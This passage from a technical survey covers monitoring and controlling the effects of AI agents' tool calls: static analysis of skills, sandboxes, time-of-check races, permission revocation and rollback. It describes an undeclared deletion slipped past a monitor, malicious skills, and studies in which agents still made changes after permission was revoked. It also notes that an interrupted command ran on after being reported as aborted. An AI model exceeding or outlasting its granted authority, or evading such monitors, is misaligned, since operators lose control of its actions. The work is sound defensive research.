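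The monitor correctly finds that $D(c) \subseteq P$ and runs the tool, which deletes both drafts. Any proof about the monitor's decisions remains valid. The owner wanted $E(c) \subseteq P$, however, and this follows from the monitor's check only if

$$E(c) \subseteq D(c).$$

Shivakumar and colleagues got an undeclared deletion past Agenra in the same way. A rollback based on the declaration would then restore A but not B.

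Declaring too many effects is safer than declaring too few for permission checks, since the worst result is that the monitor refuses a harmless call. But it can cause errors in a rollback, which might refund a payment that the tool declared but never made. A rollback therefore requires a record of which effects occurred.

### Bounding what code can do

Static analysis examines code without running it and can consider every possible execution. When a sound analysis cannot determine exactly what a program will do, it assumes the broadest possibility, so it may report effects that never happen but does not miss any that can.

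The analyser first has to find the code that a tool call runs. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that ordinary analysers look for the entry points of familiar web frameworks and often miss MCP tools, which developers register in many ways.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies static analysis to skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. The method uses eight types of resource, including files, the network and the shell, and four levels of access:

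$$\text{NONE} \sqsubseteq \text{READ} \sqsubseteq \text{WRITE} \sqsubseteq \text{ADMIN}.$$

For each resource $r$, the analyser infers a level $Cap_I(r)$ from the skill's contents and compares it with the declared level $Cap_D(r)$. A web address implies at least READ access to the network, and an HTTP POST request, which submits data, implies WRITE. A skill that declares only READ access to the network but contains a POST request fails the comparison.

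The main theorem is that if the analyser finds no violation, no execution of the skill uses any resource above its declared level. For an access to $r$ at level $\ell$, the proof combines two steps:

$$\ell \sqsubseteq Cap_I(r) \sqsubseteq Cap_D(r).$$

The first step assumes that the analyser has found every relevant operation. This is much harder to ensure than the second step, which is the comparison the analyser has just made. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the implementation, SkillFortify, is sound only for the operations it extracts. If a script assembles a command from fragments while it runs, the analyser may miss that command, and the theorem does not cover it. Under another theorem, the skill stays confined while it runs, but this depends on a sandbox that Bhardwaj has designed but not built.

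The proofs are conventional written ones. SkillFortify consists of 2,567 lines of Python with 473 automated tests, some of which check the algebraic laws behind the access levels. Bhardwaj evaluated it on 540 generated skills. It detected 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless ones.

These figures measure how well the tool detects malware and do not test the theorem. Matching against patterns of known attacks alone found all 250, and the information-flow analysis added none. The tool missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the name of a private one, because the package's contents do not reveal the conflict. The harmless skills were also unusually easy to recognize as harmless, because Bhardwaj generated them without suspicious behavior, whereas real skills often run commands and contact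 outside servers.

The method would not catch the clean-up step in `delete_draft` either. Deleting A and deleting B both require WRITE access to files, so a skill that declares WRITE passes the check whichever drafts it deletes.

### The three-layer method

A skill's scripts are only half of the problem, because the language model chooses which tools to call. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an adversary that can request any call at any time. The aim is to keep a skill within the set $D$ of capabilities that its manifest declares, such as reading files or contacting the network. Three layers work towards this:

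1. **Static analysis** covers the scripts. For each script $p$, an analyser computes a set $\hat{E}(p)$ that contains every effect the script could have, and checks that $D$ covers it. If the script uses a construct such as `eval`, which runs text as code, the analyser assumes that any effect is possible. The theorem is that a script that passes has no undeclared effects, provided that the analyser is sound.
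2. **Verified dispatch** covers the model. All calls go through one function, whose type accepts only calls with a capability in $D$. The theorem is that no other call reaches a tool, whatever the model requests. It assumes that no route bypasses the function.
3. **Bounded model checking** looks for a session in which something changes without a matching approved entry in the audit log. If the search finds none among sessions of up to $K$ calls, the theorem is that no session of that length has this fault. A check at run time covers longer sessions.

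The first two layers depend on each other. Dispatch can stop the model from calling an undeclared tool, but it does not monitor what an approved script does. Static analysis checks the script but cannot predict which tools the model will call.

A fourth theorem combines the layers. Let $\tau$ be the record of a session and $\Pi_C(\tau)$ the kinds of capability that appear in it. The theorem is that every session satisfies

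$$\Pi_C(\tau) \subseteq D.$$

This claim is too strong as written, because Metere's record includes refused requests and an adversarial model can request a capability outside $D$ at any time. The argument does support the more useful claim that no effect outside $D$ occurs, given a sound analyser and a correct runtime. But that claim covers only kinds of capability. The static layer can also compare file paths, but if the declared path covers the whole drafts folder, a script could delete B as well as A and still pass.

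Metere sketches the proofs, and the published software uses simpler methods than the sketches describe. The static layer searches for text patterns, which can miss operations that a sound analyser would have to catch. The dispatcher checks each call as it arrives, like an ordinary reference monitor, instead of relying on a type checker. The third layer tries every possible sequence of calls. All 53 unit tests pass, but they cover chosen cases and do not prove that the software meets the theorems' assumptions.

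In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches web pages and summarizes them. Its manifest declares access to one group of websites and permission to read a cache folder. The analysis finds that the script also writes to the cache, so the operator has to declare this effect or change the script. Metere reports that an SMT solver found no logging fault in sessions of up to 100 calls. The published software could not repeat this search by trying every sequence, because three declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else give $4^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{60}$. Metere considers exhaustive search practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, which gives about 214 million sequences.

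The runtime repeats the checks when it loads a skill, so it doesn't have to rely on the author's results and can detect code that has changed since certification. Once a skill passes, its declared irreversible calls no longer need human approval, so an effect that the text patterns miss could also escape human review.

### Checking effects as they happen

Static analysis often cannot tell which file a tool will change, because the path is supplied when the tool is called. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, combines static analysis with small sandboxes inside the tool. Its main example is `write_file`, which is described only as writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. This could leak information about a private project.

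Their analyser summarizes the code's effects in a "synopsis", which here includes writing to files and to the network. The agent's software can then block the tool while the user is working on sensitive code. The developer has to wrap file writes in a sandbox that receives a policy with each call, such as "write only in the workspace folder". The analyser verifies that no effect bypasses the sandboxes and that the tool cannot alter the policy it receives.

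Shell commands run in a temporary copy of the file system, and the sandbox checks their changes when they finish. If `delete_draft` used a shell command to remove A and B, the sandbox could catch the second deletion by comparing the observed changes with the permitted ones. Enforcing the policy would then not require an accurate declaration, though a rollback would still require a record of what changed.

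Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios using recorded sessions of Claude models. Each scenario had one version in which the agent did only what the user intended and another with an unwanted effect, such as publishing a secret key to GitHub.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted effects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
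| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases illustrate the design but are too few to estimate how often it fails. The experiment also assumed that a suitable policy was available for every request. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict type system makes effects easier to identify. Python, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues describe as the most widely used language for MCP servers, is much harder to analyse soundly.

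### Effects inside a remote service

All of these methods need access to the tool's code or control over the machine it runs on. A user of a remote service usually has neither. If two services accept the same deletion requests and return the same replies, but one secretly keeps a copy of each deleted draft, no check on the client's side can distinguish them.

Sandboxes have the same limitation. The prototype from Adam and colleagues can restrict which websites a tool contacts, but a tool may contact the same site to read a social media post or to publish one. They suggest providers could publish contracts describing the effects of each request. Remote attestation, in which special hardware confirms which program a server is running, could show that a service runs code that someone has analysed. This requires the provider's cooperation, and if that code calls another outside service, that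 service would need to be checked too.

Otherwise, the operator has to rely on the provider's documentation and promises, or look for evidence from outside the tool. Listing all drafts before and after a call would show that draft B had disappeared, and a bank statement can reveal a payment that a tool failed to report. Such evidence is available only after the tool has acted, and it covers only what the operator can inspect. A secret copy of a deleted draft would not appear in any list the service provides.

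## The gap between approval and effect

Even when a tool does what it declares, some time passes between the monitor's decision and the effect. In that time, the facts behind the decision can change, or the owner can withdraw the permission while the approved work continues.

### Conditions that change after a check

Suppose a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file and writes. If the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file just after the check, the program overwrites the passwords. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability. A standard defence is to make the check and the use a single atomic operation, so that nothing else can happen between them.

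Agents leave long gaps between tool calls because the language model has to process each result before it makes the next call. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it has not changed. Fusing the two calls into one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The shorter gap makes an accident or attack less likely, but the second step still acts on the current state even if it has changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found the same kind of race condition in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

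Checking again just before acting has the same weakness. One example is a bot that reviews and merges pull requests, or proposed code changes, for the Bazel software project. A pull request's author can replace its latest version, called the head commit, at any time. According to Bazel's *bcr-pr-reviewer* change notes, the bot fetched the head commit a second time and stopped if it differed from the one it had analysed. But its request to merge did not name a commit, so GitHub would merge whatever was at the head when the request arrived. The developers fixed this by including the analysed commit's identifier (SHA) in the request. GitHub refuses such a request if the head has changed.

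### Work that outlasts its permission

Withdrawing permission can fail even when the target of the action stays the same. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back only the branch awaiting approval. Another action in the same step could go ahead, so a person might reject a plan after the agent had already sent an email. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model planned both actions in one step. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

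Cancelling an action also does not always stop it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a user who interrupts a 30-second command. The agent's software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its change. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under the July 2026 version of MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Zhu and Wang point out that letting a permission expire does not undo an effect that is already on its way.

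### From a grant to an effect

An operator who revokes a permission wants to know when it is really over. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, presents EffectBound, a method and tool for deciding whether a service's interface allows anyone to answer that truthfully. It follows authority along a chain:

$$g \to a \to c \to F \to e.$$

An agent that may email people in the company directory illustrates the five parts:

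- The **grant** $g$ is the standing permission to email people in the directory.
- An **authorization instance** $a$ is one use of the grant, such as the monitor's approval of a particular email to Alice.
- A **continuation** $c$ is anything that carries this approval towards its effect, such as the email waiting in a queue.
- The **effect frontier** $F$ is the last point at which the effect can still be prevented. Here it is the moment when the company's mail server hands over the message.
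- The **effect** $e$ is the delivered message.

Let $H$ be the history of earlier effects, and let $\varphi$ be the application's policy, which equals 1 for acceptable histories. An effect is acceptable when the authorization covers it and the policy accepts the resulting history:

$$\text{AuthorizedSafe}(a,H,e) \iff \text{Permitted}(a,e) \wedge \varphi(H \cdot e) = 1.$$

All other effects are rejected. The mediator is the software that controls the agent's requests. A continuation is open if it could still lead to a rejected effect without the mediator getting a further opportunity to stop it.

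### Three meanings of "revoked"

Suppose an administrator removes Alice from the directory while the email to her is in the queue, and the policy forbids sending her anything after that. "Her access is revoked" could then mean any of three things:

- **Future-use closure:** the grant can no longer produce new authorizations. This is true once the monitor refuses every new email to Alice.
- **Effect closure:** no authorization already issued can still reach a rejected effect.
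- **Quiescence:** no work under those authorizations can still cross the frontier.

Future-use closure does not guarantee effect closure, because the monitor can refuse every new email to Alice while the old one is still in the queue. Effect closure does not guarantee quiescence either. If the mail server deletes the email to Alice but keeps one to Bob, who is still in the directory, work remains, but it can lead only to an effect that the policy accepts.

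Quiescence implies effect closure, since work that cannot cross the frontier cannot cause a rejected effect. But requiring quiescence would hold up Bob's email needlessly. Effect closure also does not prevent new approvals. Even if the queue is empty, the monitor could approve another email to Alice tomorrow. Santos-Grueiro therefore regards a grant's authority as over only when the grant has future-use closure and every authorization issued under it has effect closure. EffectBound calls this combination lineage closure.

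### Why reading again cannot help

GitHub's MCP server has a tool called `merge_pull_request`. In the version that Santos-Grueiro tested, an agent can read the head commit and request a merge, but cannot make the merge conditional on a particular commit. Suppose an application has approved commit $h_1$ of pull request 42. The application must merge $h_1$ if it is still the head commit, and must never merge a different commit, $h_2$.

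In one possible world, $A$, the head stays at $h_1$. In another, $U$, someone may move it to $h_2$ after the mediator's last read. Every read so far has returned $h_1$ in both worlds, so the mediator has to choose the same action in both.

| Next action | World $A$ | World $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Merges $h_1$, as required | May merge $h_2$, which is forbidden |
| Read again | Returns $h_1$, with the merge still to do | Returns $h_1$, and the head may move afterwards |
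| Abort | Fails to complete the required merge | Safe |

Santos-Grueiro calls such a pair an authorization twin. Whatever method it uses, the mediator either risks a forbidden merge in $U$ or fails to finish the work in $A$. More reads do not help because the head can always move after the last read. Choosing at random does not help either, because a guarantee requires every action that might be chosen to be safe. A more capable language model using the same tools has the same limit.

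The argument needs both requirements because a mediator could meet the safety requirement alone by always aborting. It also needs a complete list of what the mediator can observe and do, because a single overlooked control could let it meet both.

GitHub's programming interface has such a control, the SHA condition that fixed the Bazel bot. When the mediator sets this condition to $h_1$, GitHub merges $h_1$ in world $A$ and refuses in world $U$ if the head has moved. In 25 paired tests on GitHub's interface, requests without the condition merged the wrong commit every time the head moved, while requests with it never did and completed all 25 legitimate merges. A run through the official MCP server confirmed that the server could merge $h_2$ after the agent had read $h_1$.

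Agent tools may often lose controls of this kind. Santos-Grueiro traced one relevant control for each of 20 operations, from the service's own interface to a programming library and then to an agent tool. The libraries kept all 20 controls, while the tools kept 11, omitted two, weakened two and moved five to a different decision point.

### Binding, rechecking and draining

The SHA condition is one of three repairs that Santos-Grueiro tested on six paths in four systems. The systems were GitHub, Kafka, Kubernetes (which runs software across many machines), and NATS (which passes messages between programs). Each trial paused some authorized work, changed the permission or the target if the case required it, waited for the system to report success, and then released the work.

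| Case | What could still happen | Repair | Rejected effects before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge | The tool merges a newer commit | Bind | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| NATS redelivery | One approved message takes effect twice | Bind | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kubernetes object | Kubernetes stores an object altered after the check | Recheck | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Kubernetes permission | A request continues after revocation | Recheck | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
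| NATS purge | A program publishes a result after the purge | Drain | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka write | A request adds a record after revocation | Drain | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The repaired systems also completed all the authorized work in these trials. The tests deliberately created the bad timing, so the figures show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they do.

**Binding** ties the effect to exactly what the application approved. NATS may deliver a message again if it gets no acknowledgment, which can turn one approved action into two. If both deliveries carry the same identifier, the receiving system can discard the second, but only while it still stores that identifier. In one test, the system kept the identifier for 0.5 seconds, so a retry after 0.8 seconds produced a second effect.

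**Rechecking** repeats the decision after the last relevant change. In the Kubernetes permission case, the test paused a request that Kubernetes had already permitted, then deleted the only rule that allowed it. Kubernetes refused new requests but still carried out the old one. It refused the old request too when it checked permission again after the pause. However, checking again and storing the object were not one atomic step, so a revocation between them could still come too late.

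**Draining** means waiting for running work to finish when that work will not be checked again. An administrator can purge stored messages from NATS, and its counters will then show no stored or pending messages. But a program that received a message before the purge may still be processing it, and can then publish a result. The counters are accurate but cover only what is inside NATS. Draining tracks these programs and reports success only after they finish. The NATS maintainers said they had intended purging and processing to be separate, so the application has to handle this itself.

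### Kafka after every broker had agreed

Kafka stores streams of records, called topics, on servers called brokers. An access control list determines who may add records to a topic. When an administrator deletes a user's permission, Kafka may report that the deletion is complete before every broker has applied it. In all ten trials, a lagging broker authorized a write and added the record after Kafka had reported the deletion complete.

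Santos-Grueiro first tried to solve this by waiting until every broker had applied the deletion. From then on, no broker would authorize a new write, a property called future-use closure. Santos-Grueiro then paused a request just after a broker had authorized it, and released the request only after every broker had applied the deletion. The broker still added the record.

The original model of Kafka ended when every broker had applied the deletion. It was correct up to that point, but Kafka could still have stopped the write later, just before adding the record to its log, so the effect frontier was at the log. A proof based on the original model would have been valid but would have given the administrator false assurance.

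The repair, called Effect Fence, extends the guarantee to the log:

1. When a broker authorizes a write, it records the current version of the permission, called an epoch, and issues a lease that lasts until the broker has added the record.
2. Revocation closes the epoch, so no further request can get a lease under it.
3. Effect Fence waits until all leases under the closed epoch have ended and every broker has shown that it has applied the deletion since its last restart.
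4. It then reports that the revocation is complete.

An old write may still reach the log while Effect Fence is waiting. The policy forbids such writes only after the report, so the delay makes the report true without cancelling work in progress. To find out which parts were necessary, Santos-Grueiro ran five versions eight times each:

| Version | No old write can follow the report | Unrelated writes continue |
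|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests, but do not wait for old ones | No | Yes |
| Check epochs, but do not wait for old requests | No | Yes |
| Wait once, but keep accepting new requests | No | Yes |
| Stop all writes on the broker and wait | Yes | No |
| Effect Fence's leases for the revoked permission | Yes | Yes |

Santos-Grueiro compared the full version with unmodified Kafka in 12 matched runs at each of two loads, on a small cluster of three brokers, and found that it added noticeable overhead.

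| Programs writing at once | Median change in throughput | Median change in 99th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | −18.9% | +89.1 ms |
| 128 | −15.0% | +2.3 ms |

These are rough estimates. At the higher load, the change in throughput ranged from a 42.4% loss to a 23.4% gain, partly because of other, uncontrolled activity on the test machine. Revocation was usually quick. When the brokers' records were up to date, Effect Fence reported success a median of 18.6 ms after Kafka completed the deletion.

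The guarantee covers ordinary writes by one user to one topic, on a fixed set of brokers. It excludes transactions and other credentials the user might hold. The implementation is a 644-line prototype that attaches to Kafka's code from outside, and a production version would need a permanent hook inside Kafka.

### What the proofs cover

EffectBound takes a finite model that an analyst writes from evidence about the service. The model lists the possible events, what the mediator can observe and do, the policy, and the work that must finish. EffectBound returns a strategy that satisfies every requirement, a certificate that no strategy can, or "unsupported" if the evidence is insufficient.

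The calculation works backwards from success. Let $q$ be the set of histories that fit what the mediator has seen so far. Let $G$ contain every $q$ in which the required work is finished, all reports are true and no violation has occurred. For an action $u$, $\text{Out}(q,u)$ is the set of situations that may follow. Then

$$\text{Win}_0 = G,$$

$$\text{Win}_{n+1} = G \cup \{q \text{ safe} : \text{some } u \text{ has } \emptyset \neq \text{Out}(q,u) \subseteq \text{Win}_n\}.$$

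The mediator can guarantee success exactly when the starting situation belongs to one of these sets. In the GitHub case, the starting situation contains both worlds, $A$ and $U$. Merging could violate the policy, reading leaves the same uncertainty, and aborting misses the required merge, so with only these actions the starting situation is not in any $\text{Win}_n$. If a conditional merge is also available, GitHub either merges $h_1$ or refuses because the head has moved, which is acceptable in world $U$. Both outcomes belong to $G$, so the starting situation is in $\text{Win}_1$.

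Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that this calculation gives the right answer for every finite model of the required form. Lean also checked the 17 published results (two strategies and 15 impossibility certificates), so an error in the search program could not have made any of them false. For Kafka, a Lean proof shows that Effect Fence's protocol grants no lease after an epoch closes, and reports success only when every broker has applied the deletion and no old lease remains. The proof covers a finite model of the protocol, not the Java code. A separate program checks recorded runs of that code one at a time.

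None of these proofs establishes that the analyst has included every route to the effect. Each assumption about a service's behavior had support from at least two of three kinds of evidence: documentation, source code or interface specifications, and experiments. When support was missing, EffectBound returned no verdict, as happened for seven of eight operations in one audit. But it cannot detect a route that is missing from both the evidence and the model. The experiment with the paused request revealed the omission in the Kafka model.

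The analyst is also responsible for choosing the effect. Effect Fence guarantees that, after the report, no old write reaches the log of the broker in charge. If another program reads an earlier record and sends an email about it, the email is a separate effect with its own frontier, and the Kafka result does not cover it.

### Authorization at the moment of commitment

Rechecking is most reliable when the service that makes the change checks the permission in the same atomic step. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) develops this idea, called commit-time authorization. The paper begins with 17 security advisories about three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved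 a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it.

Commit-time authorization requires at least one complete justification for the exact effect. A justification includes a live approval and any facts that the approval depended on, which must still be true. Any earlier steps it requires must be finished, and the route by which the request arrived must still be valid. All these parts have to belong together. Suppose Approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, someone gives Approval 4 for that version, and its owner then revokes it. A careless check could find a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), and allow the change. Yet nobody currently approves a change to version 8. If $J$ is a justification and $s$ one of the required parts, the correct test is

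$$\exists J\; \forall s:\ J \text{ satisfies } s,$$

whereas the careless check tests only $\forall s\; \exists J$.

CommitGate, the accompanying software, selects a complete justification, and the service rechecks that justification as it makes the change. In tests with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, ticket owners changed the facts while 28 writes were waiting for approval. Without CommitGate, LangChain applied all 28 writes without valid authority, while CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 ms.

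Telling the agent about a revocation helps, but it cannot replace the check. In a separate study that altered permissions or circumstances 36 times per model, GPT-5.6 Sol made 25 unauthorized changes without a notice and one with a notice. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, notices reduced the count only from 26 to 15, largely because it often sent the write before a notice could arrive. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such failures. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the agent was due to change a customer's record. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave full credit because it compares only the final database.

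Immediate revocation is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In that case, CommitGate uses a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact effect that expires after a set time. If the owner revokes the approval, the reservation remains valid until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but can cause legitimate requests to fail. With 16 workers writing to different targets from a separate machine, 96.75% of requests finished within a 100 ms limit, and all finished within 300 ms.

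Other designs place similar checks at the end of the process. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recomputes the requested action at commitment, and *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) checks for revocation and verifies who is carrying out the action. All of these designs need a service that can check and act in one step. An agent limited to the GitHub tool that Santos-Grueiro tested cannot request a combined check and action.

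### Why compensation does not cancel a violation

If the tool merges the unapproved commit $h_2$, the agent can reverse the merge a minute later. This is compensation, a new action that counteracts the earlier one. Whether it satisfies the policy depends on when the policy applies. EffectBound requires every prefix of an execution $\rho$, meaning everything that has happened up to each time $t$, to be safe:

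$$\forall t:\ \text{SafePrefix}(\rho_{\le t}).$$

After the merge, the history is $\langle\text{merge } h_2\rangle$, which the policy rejects. Reversing the merge extends the history to $\langle\text{merge } h_2, \text{reverse merge}\rangle$ but does not remove the rejected prefix, so the requirement still fails. This is Schneider's condition that no continuation repairs a violation. To comply, the mediator has to act before the frontier, for instance by holding the effect until the last check.

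An owner could choose a weaker policy that applies only at the end of the day, such as "the project contains only approved commits". Reversing the merge would satisfy this policy, but the policy would still allow an automatic system to release $h_2$ to customers during the minute before the reversal. Removing the commit from the project would not recall the copies that customers had downloaded. Zhu and Wang likewise regard compensation as weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures.

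## What a complete rollback has to undo

Suppose a company asks an agent to replace the secret key that its reporting service uses to reach cloud storage. The agent creates a new key, edits the service's configuration to use it, and revokes the old key. It emails the team, asking anyone who uses the old key to switch. The next morning, the operator notices that the new key carries far wider permissions than the old one and wants to undo the change. The agent's software had saved a checkpoint, a copy of some of its state, before the task began. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the old configuration file, but that file names a key that no longer works. The new key still exists, and the team has already read the email.

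Few researchers have built ways to undo a task like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works by the operations each one covers. Most of the works concern agents that keep information between sessions. Of the 435, 269 cover retrieving stored information and only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. Rollback here includes three different abilities: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest. Their collection centres on memory and is not a census, so the proportion may differ for agent software in general.

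### Coverage and discharge

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a rollback complete. Tallam defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint, plus compensating actions for operations that have already taken effect. Those actions run only "if available", so a rollback can finish without compensating for a sent email. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures completeness over everything derived from a faulty item, including summaries, cached plans, permissions and external outputs, but counts only what someone has discovered. A rollback that repaired all eight known effects would get a perfect score even if two others remained undiscovered.

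No definition of "effect-complete rollback" appears to be in common use, so the one below combines these ideas with older research on crash recovery. Let $E$ contain every effect that the agent's calls have caused since the checkpoint or can still cause, and let $L$ contain the effects on record. The first requirement is coverage, $E \subseteq L$, which means that no effect is missing from the record. The second is discharge, which means that every effect in $E$ meets at least one of these conditions:

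- The system never released it. For example, the email was still in a queue and the rollback deleted it.
- The rollback exactly reversed it.
- The rollback compensated for it, and the result is equivalent to the earlier state by a standard that the owner stated in advance.

Any other effect is residue:

$$R = \{e \in E : e \text{ is not discharged}\}.$$

The rollback is effect-complete when $E \subseteq L$ and $R = \emptyset$.

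Both requirements depend on a declared boundary, which lists the things whose changes count, and a set of observers, the people and systems that must find the result acceptable. In an experiment in *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created a database table with automatic row numbers and then deleted it. The database program, SQLite, kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. Someone who uses the database only to look up customers would never notice, but a program that compares the full list of tables would. The leftover table is residue only if such a program is among the observers.

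Whether a rollback is complete also depends on how closely the result must match the original state. After a refund, a customer's balance is the same as before the payment, but the bank statement has two extra lines. The refund undoes the payment if the owner asked for the same balance, but not if the owner asked for the same statement. The owner has to choose the standard before the agent acts, because almost any outcome would pass if the standard could be set loosely enough afterwards.

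A complete rollback must also account for consumable authority. If the agent used a one-time approval to send the email, restoring a checkpoint from before the email should not by itself make that approval available again. The approval should be restored only if there is proof that the email never went out and no longer can, as in Zhu and Wang's budget protocol.

Coverage can fail even when every tool declares its effects correctly, because software can crash after an effect occurs but before it is recorded. Jia, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (2026) with Logos, an agent system that writes each tool result to a permanent log. They killed the process running the agent at four points in a tool call, 20 times each. All 80 sessions recovered, but when the process died after the tool returned and before the result was logged,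 the replacement process ran the call again. The tools in their benchmark can safely repeat a call, but a payment tool would have paid twice. Zhu and Wang's protocol avoids this gap by recording each payment as uncertain before sending the request.

### Output that nobody can take back

Crash-recovery researchers faced the problem of external effects long before AI agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) considers groups of processes that exchange messages and restart from checkpoints after a failure. The processes can return to an earlier state together, but they cannot rely on the outside world to do the same. For example, a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed.

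If a cash machine dispenses $100, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the withdrawal, its records will still include the $100 that the customer has taken. To prevent such errors, a system must save enough information before sending any output to the outside world to recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. Saving this information delays every output. The system must also store messages from outside before processing them, because the sender may be unable to repeat them.

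This solution ensures that a record of the withdrawal survives. It does not help an operator who wants to return to the state before an email was sent, because better records cannot bring the email back. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) applies the same kind of model to agents. Even a checkpoint of every process in an agent's system may not restore everything the agent's work depends on, because mailboxes, payment systems and remote services lie outside that system. The operator can only hold an output back until it is safe to release, or compensate for it afterwards. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two.

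### When exact reversal is possible

Inside a system's own boundary, software can promise more than compensation. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, present Cordis, a framework that can remove a software component from a running program and undo the changes the component made. They model an effect as a function that takes the current state $\gamma$ and returns two things, a new state $\delta$ and an inverse $g$ with

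$$g(\delta) = \gamma.$$

The inverse is only required to work from $\delta$, the state the effect produced. If something else changes the state before the inverse runs, the equation no longer guarantees anything.

Shi, Zhang and Cui give two conditions for a location, such as a file or a region of memory, to lie inside the boundary. The system must have exclusive control over changes to it and must be able to restore its previous state. A scratch file that only the system can reach meets both, but a file on the same disk that other programs read or write does not. Designers therefore have to draw the boundary around individual locations rather than kinds of storage. They can bring a location inside by routing all access to it through a component that supplies an inverse for every operation, but this adds overhead to each access.

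Some operations cross the boundary partway through. To send an email, an agent first opens a connection to the mail server, which it can later close. It then sends the message, which it cannot take back. In the Cordis model, this second step leaves the tracked state unchanged, so the software neither records nor reverses it. The theorem that recovery restores the original state therefore holds even though the email has been delivered. An effect-complete rollback must also record effects that no inverse can undo. Jia and colleagues draw the same boundary for agents and give a payment as an example of something a system can record but not undo.

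Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the previous state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has permission to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that lists old values may satisfy the first requirement but not the other two. The second is easy to overlook, because an agent may have permission to revoke a key but not to issue a replacement. The third excludes cases where the stored data returns to its old value after people have learned something from the new one.

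### Two sets of reversibility classes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by how far they can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi proposed five classes in November. The table shows the two sets side by side.

| What can be done afterwards | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Exact reversal | Reversible | R1, restorable |
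| A further action that leads to an acceptable state | Compensable | R2, compensable at a bounded, knowable cost |
| Recovery that needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover |
| No recovery or adequate compensation | Irreversible | R4, irreversible |

The term "idempotent" can mislead. Zhai, Li and Wang use it for actions that do not change the world, such as reading a file. In MCP's annotations it means "safe to repeat", which also covers deleting a draft, even though that cannot be undone without a backup.

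Zhai and colleagues also separate the agent's knowledge, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the agent's knowledge by truncating the context, but changes to the world are only partly reversible. From this they derive a limit on what an agent can do when a user changes a request midway. If the new request conflicts with a compensable action, the agent has to compensate for that action. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, but the result is useful in practice because it implies that a more capable model would face the same limit. Developers can relax the limit only by changing the tools or delaying the irreversible steps.

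Email is classified differently in the two schemes. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which classification fits depends on what was wrong with the email. If it gave the wrong time for a meeting, a correction is an adequate remedy. If it contained a list of salaries, no later message can undo the disclosure. Disclosure needs separate treatment because an operator can remove text from the agent's context but can't make a reader forget it.

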